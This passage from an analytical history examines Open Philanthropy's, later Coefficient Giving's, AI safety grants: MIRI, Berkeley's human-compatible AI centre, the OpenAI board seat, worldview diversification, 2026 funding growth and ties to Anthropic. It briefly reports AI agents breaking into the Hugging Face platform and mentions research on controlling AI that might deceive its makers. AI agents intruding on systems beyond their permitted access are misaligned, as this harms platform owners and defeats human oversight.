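Some of these are reasons to reward past work, which is fair but does not show that more money would reduce the risk. The review was also hard to interpret. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, their verdict was weak evidence about MIRI's progress, but a donor who accepts such an argument has no way to find out that a group is failing. Granting a third of the larger yearly sum looks like the sort of compromise that Karnofsky had warned against in his essay on hits-based giving that April, though it gave the staff another year to learn.

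MIRI (2016) announced the gift as its largest grant to date. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). That came to $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum it had rejected 14 months earlier.

### A centre for Stuart Russell

Also in August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy (2016) described the grant as a way to build the field of AI safety, because a centre would give researchers somewhere to learn about the subject, let those already interested spend more time on it, and establish it as a normal part of computer science. The staff were studying how earlier philanthropists had built fields, and had the impression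 that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. They also knew of no other mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was as focused on the risks of AI.

The grant for Russell's centre was easier to justify than the grant to MIRI, because Open Philanthropy's staff could say what would happen without it. Russell did not plan to announce a centre unless he got substantial new funding, and the staff knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon.

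They also forecast a 50% chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their relevant advisers would consider its reputation in the field reasonably good. Their own grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so the centre would need money from others to reach that level of spending. Meeting both conditions would not show whether its research made AI safer. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2021 with $11,955,246 over another five years.

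| Grantee | Date | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1,186,000 | Up to three years | Varied by project |
| MIRI | August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | $500,000 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Five years | $1.1 million |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | Three years | $10 million |
| MIRI, renewal | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | $1.25 million |
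| Center for Human-Compatible AI, renewal | 2021 | $11,955,246 | Five years | $2.4 million |

### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

OpenAI, then a non-profit, approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a partnership in which it would give $30 million in general support, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member.

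Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it made the grant more for this partnership than for anything the money would pay for. Its staff believed that the few laboratories trying to build transformative AI would be essential to safety research, because they employed leading researchers and could make the subject respectable. The staff considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best examples. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and press for value alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

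The staff expected the size of the grant to OpenAI to surprise people. They argued that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than any group working only on safety. They also found it hard to plan ten years ahead, so they preferred being able to respond to many possible futures to betting on one line of research. This was an important change from 2015, when nearly everything they considered funding was research.

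Open Philanthropy disclosed a conflict of interest in the grant. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The staff had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories largely on their technical advisers' word. They also consulted other laboratories and safety organisations, but they still lacked independent advice from two people whose judgement they usually relied on.

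The best-known early criticism came from Ben Hoffman, who had been a research analyst at GiveWell in 2015. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), he wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The three earlier grants in the table total about $7.2 million, which supports his claim. Hoffman argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something other than money. He thought this was an endorsement of a company building AI by a funder known for worrying about it.

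OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, so $30 million was about 3% of its expected funding. Open Philanthropy saw this as an advantage, because it did not like to provide too much of any organisation's income. But threatening to withdraw such a small share would have had little effect, so its influence had to come from Karnofsky's vote and his ability to persuade. OpenAI would have Open Philanthropy's endorsement whether or not he persuaded anyone.

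Other critics thought the grant might have done harm by helping OpenAI to speed up AI development. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter defended the grant, recalling that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's leaders, had offered the seat as a friendly invitation, not as something to sell. The commenter credited Karnofsky with making room on the board for questions about safety and governance, but added that it is hard to show what any one board member changed. The commenter also thought it was a misunderstanding that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. That is a good answer to critics who blame Open Philanthropy for OpenAI's existence, but not to the narrower complaint that the money and the endorsement helped it grow.

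Karnofsky defended the OpenAI grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* (Patel). He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been harmful overall, and guessed that another company in its place would have cared less about the risks. He said one purpose of the grant was to take part in OpenAI's decisions at a crucial early time. He did not accept that the grant had done more harm than good.

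Open Philanthropy's tests for renewal were whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant force for reducing the risks, and whether Karnofsky's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. OpenAI became one of the most important AI companies, so the staff had picked an organisation worth influencing, but the evidence that they influenced it is much weaker. Karnofsky sat on the board from 2017 to 2021. In late 2020, Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial and neglecting safety, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. Their departure was a bad sign for a partnership meant to keep safety central, though it does not show what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky.

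### Dividing the money without a common score

The staff did not compare these grants with bednets in any of their explanations. In December 2016, Karnofsky explained in *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) why no such comparison was necessary. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour proven charities for the world's poorest people, another the welfare of farm animals, and another the prevention of global catastrophes. **Worldview diversification** means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

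He used chickens to illustrate the difficulty. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns to persuade companies to stop using caged hens could spare 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If that made two years of each hen's life 25% better, a dollar would buy the equivalent of 100 years of hen life, or one year for a cent. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's should think the campaigns 10,000 times as good as bednets, while someone who believes that hens do not suffer in a way that matters should think the campaigns worthless. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the true value of a year of a hen's life made the two about equally good.

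Karnofsky believed that money has sharply diminishing returns within a cause, which was a reason not to spend everything on the most promising worldview. For causes such as farm animals and AI, he guessed that beyond a certain point ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. He still took the case for concentrating the money seriously, because a philanthropist who fails does not go bankrupt and has less reason than an investor to spread risks.

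He imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the rest. Suppose the funder has ten equal sums of money, and the first sum given to a worldview does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in any other. Suppose also that giving all ten sums to the best worldview only doubles the good done there, to 10 units. Giving one sum to each worldview does 5 + 9, or 14 units, so diversifying is better even for somebody who cares only about expected value.

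Karnofsky recognised that this argument has a limit. On the same assumptions, concentrating the money becomes better once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, and his chicken example involved a factor of 10,000. His reply will not persuade anyone who trusts such ratios. He said he could not take them at face value, for much the same reasons he preferred cluster thinking, and that he tended to regard the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable.

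Another of Karnofsky's arguments works even if the worldviews can't be compared. He imagined people with different values who must agree on how to use money before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with a great fortune should put some of it into each person's most important cause, up to the point of diminishing returns. He reckoned that the rich person would lose at most half of what they could have achieved by their own values, while everybody else would gain enormously. He also saw practical benefits in supporting several causes, because staff who know them can move money quickly if the funder changes its mind, and can advise donors with different beliefs.

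The funder has since changed the order of these arguments. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* calls the argument from moral disagreement the most compelling, and treats diminishing returns as a further reason that would hold even if all values could be measured on one scale. It names four worldviews, which are global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The funder generally divides money between them according to how credible it finds each one overall, and accepts that this will not do the most good by any single standard.

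The rule meant that Open Philanthropy never had to show that a dollar spent on AI risk did more good than a dollar spent on malaria. Nobody could have shown that with a forecast of "at least 10%" and no estimate of what a grant would achieve. The rule also kept AI risk from absorbing the whole budget, as it might have if Open Philanthropy had multiplied a small chance of success by billions of lives. But Karnofsky deliberately did not say how much each worldview should get. Deciding how credible a worldview is takes as much judgement as rating its importance, and gives outsiders less to check.

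### From millions to a billion

In 2016, Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year over the next decade or so could probably fund the best opportunities in a cause such as AI risk, and that spending much more would do little additional good. A decade later, his successors are spending well beyond that range.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (helping a field attract and train people). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million, more than five times the OpenAI grant, for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. Redwood Research, which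 studies how to control AI systems that might deceive their makers, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, $68 million over three.

The head of this work explained the hurry by saying that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that a great deal of new philanthropic money may follow it. Organisations need time to hire people and make plans, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

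Commitments to global health have also grown. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures decided to raise that year's support for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. On 30 November they added $3.5 billion (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*), with $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria programmes in 2027 and 2028.

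| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Later commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Not announced as a total |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by about September | Not announced as a total |
| GiveWell's recommendations | – | – | $1 billion | $3.5 billion for 2027–2028 |

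These figures are commitments, not payments. By the end of November, the funder had paid for about $373 million of GiveWell's recommended grants in 2026, well under half of what it had set aside for the year.

The table suggests that money for AI has not come at the expense of malaria. But worldview diversification is easy to practise when total funding is growing and every area can have more. It would be harder if the total shrank and staff had to choose which worldview should get less money.

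Its staff have changed how they make grants, too. In 2016 they commissioned outside reviews and spent more than 100 hours on a $500,000 grant to MIRI. In 2026 a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. If transformative AI is a few years away, speed matters a good deal, and the funder says it is limited mainly by staff time. But a quick decision by two people relies even more on a small group's judgement than the 2016 decisions did, and the sums are far larger.

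### Is the field still neglected?

In 2015, the staff could find budgets for the cause totalling about $2.2 million a year. One funder alone now commits several hundred times as much, and more funders are coming, so by that measure the cause is no longer neglected.

Most of the new money will come from the AI companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that non-profits are preparing to expand. A month earlier, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company had promised 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to its stockholders' approval, with more to follow if its value rises. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the share sales of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest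 charitable organisations. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the likely total is about $40 billion a year if the new donors spend a tenth of their assets annually, which would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He added that this would still be less than a tenth of American philanthropy, and that he had "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient Giving.

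Only part of this would go to AI safety, and none of it is certain. The funder has answered the question of neglect in several ways:

- The expected money is a reason to give sooner. Organisations that grow now will be able to use it well later, and early dollars will do more good than late ones.
- Important work remains undone. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), an appeal for people to found new AI safety organisations, refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".
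- People are scarcer than money, with more promising projects than there are people to carry them out.
- Some of the work has no other natural sponsor. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff and that companies should not regulate themselves.

All four are reasonable arguments for giving more, but the last three describe gaps in the work, and almost any large field has gaps. Uri Katz made a similar point about crowded fields in 2013, and Berger replied that the amount others spend is still the place to start. By that test, AI risk would now look crowded, at least among philanthropists. Under the funder's revised criteria, a cause no longer has to be neglected if it is important enough. The rule is defensible, but it means the case for AI now depends mainly on its importance.

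If few people can do the work, extra money will go partly to higher salaries and more computing power for the same researchers, both of which Coefficient Giving encourages. These may well be worth paying for, but this is the kind of diminishing return that Karnofsky predicted in 2016.

Money that does not depend on the AI industry may still be scarce. OpenAI called in Redwood Research, among others, to analyse how a group of AI agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Stan (2026) concluded in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of AI companies. If their shares collapse, the organisations doing this work may lose their income just when the companies are most desperate to cut costs. Coefficient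 Giving's money comes mainly from Facebook, which avoids part of this problem. But it has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and has urged others to correct its blind spots.

### The funder's ties to Anthropic

Karnofsky, who first judged AI risk as a cause, now works for Anthropic, one of the companies that create that risk. He joined in January 2025, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president. Mathews and Goldman reported that he was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the dangers of its own models, and that the company had not announced his appointment. Joseph Carlsmith, who had led the team that investigated the funder's main beliefs about AI, joined in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's models (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

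The main donors also have a financial interest. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article which reported that the stake would be worth billions once the company went public. Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety".

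Critics draw different conclusions from these ties. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests, according to *Transformer*'s *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The article also quotes a warning that people could easily portray safety groups funded by AI companies' staff as a lobbying arm of Anthropic's shareholders. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, said that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of *Transformer*, which disclosed this in the article, so at least one of its grantees is willing to print criticism of it.

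Elmore's accusation is hard to test, because a funder might refuse to support a campaign to halt AI development either because it favoured Anthropic or because it thought the campaign would fail. Outsiders would need detailed reasons to tell which, and the funder publishes fewer of those than it did in 2016.

Berger answers that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He told Smith that it has less personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it supports some of the same causes as the OpenAI Foundation. Since October 2026, Coefficient Giving's standard practice has been to give any shares it receives from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies straight to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep its work on AI policy credibly independent, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits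 future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

This is a real safeguard, because neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures would normally profit when a company it had invested in succeeded. But the rule covers only the funder's future investments, and Moskovitz and Tuna had put money into Anthropic years before. A rule about shares also can't address conflicts of interest that come from marriages, old friendships or the hope of a job. Some safety groups set their own funding rules. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions.

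Anthropic's policy, which Karnofsky helped rewrite in February 2026, requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. He pointed out that Anthropic's employees could still become a major source of donations to the non-profits best suited to do the reviewing.

Moskovitz has repeatedly warned on social media that Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control, which a shareholder would not usually say in the run-up to the largest share sale in history. This does not fit the simplest version of the objection, that he supports the company because he owns part of it. But a conflict of interest can also work less directly. Staff who know where their donors' wealth lies, and who may one day apply for jobs at Anthropic, could go easy on the company without being told to.
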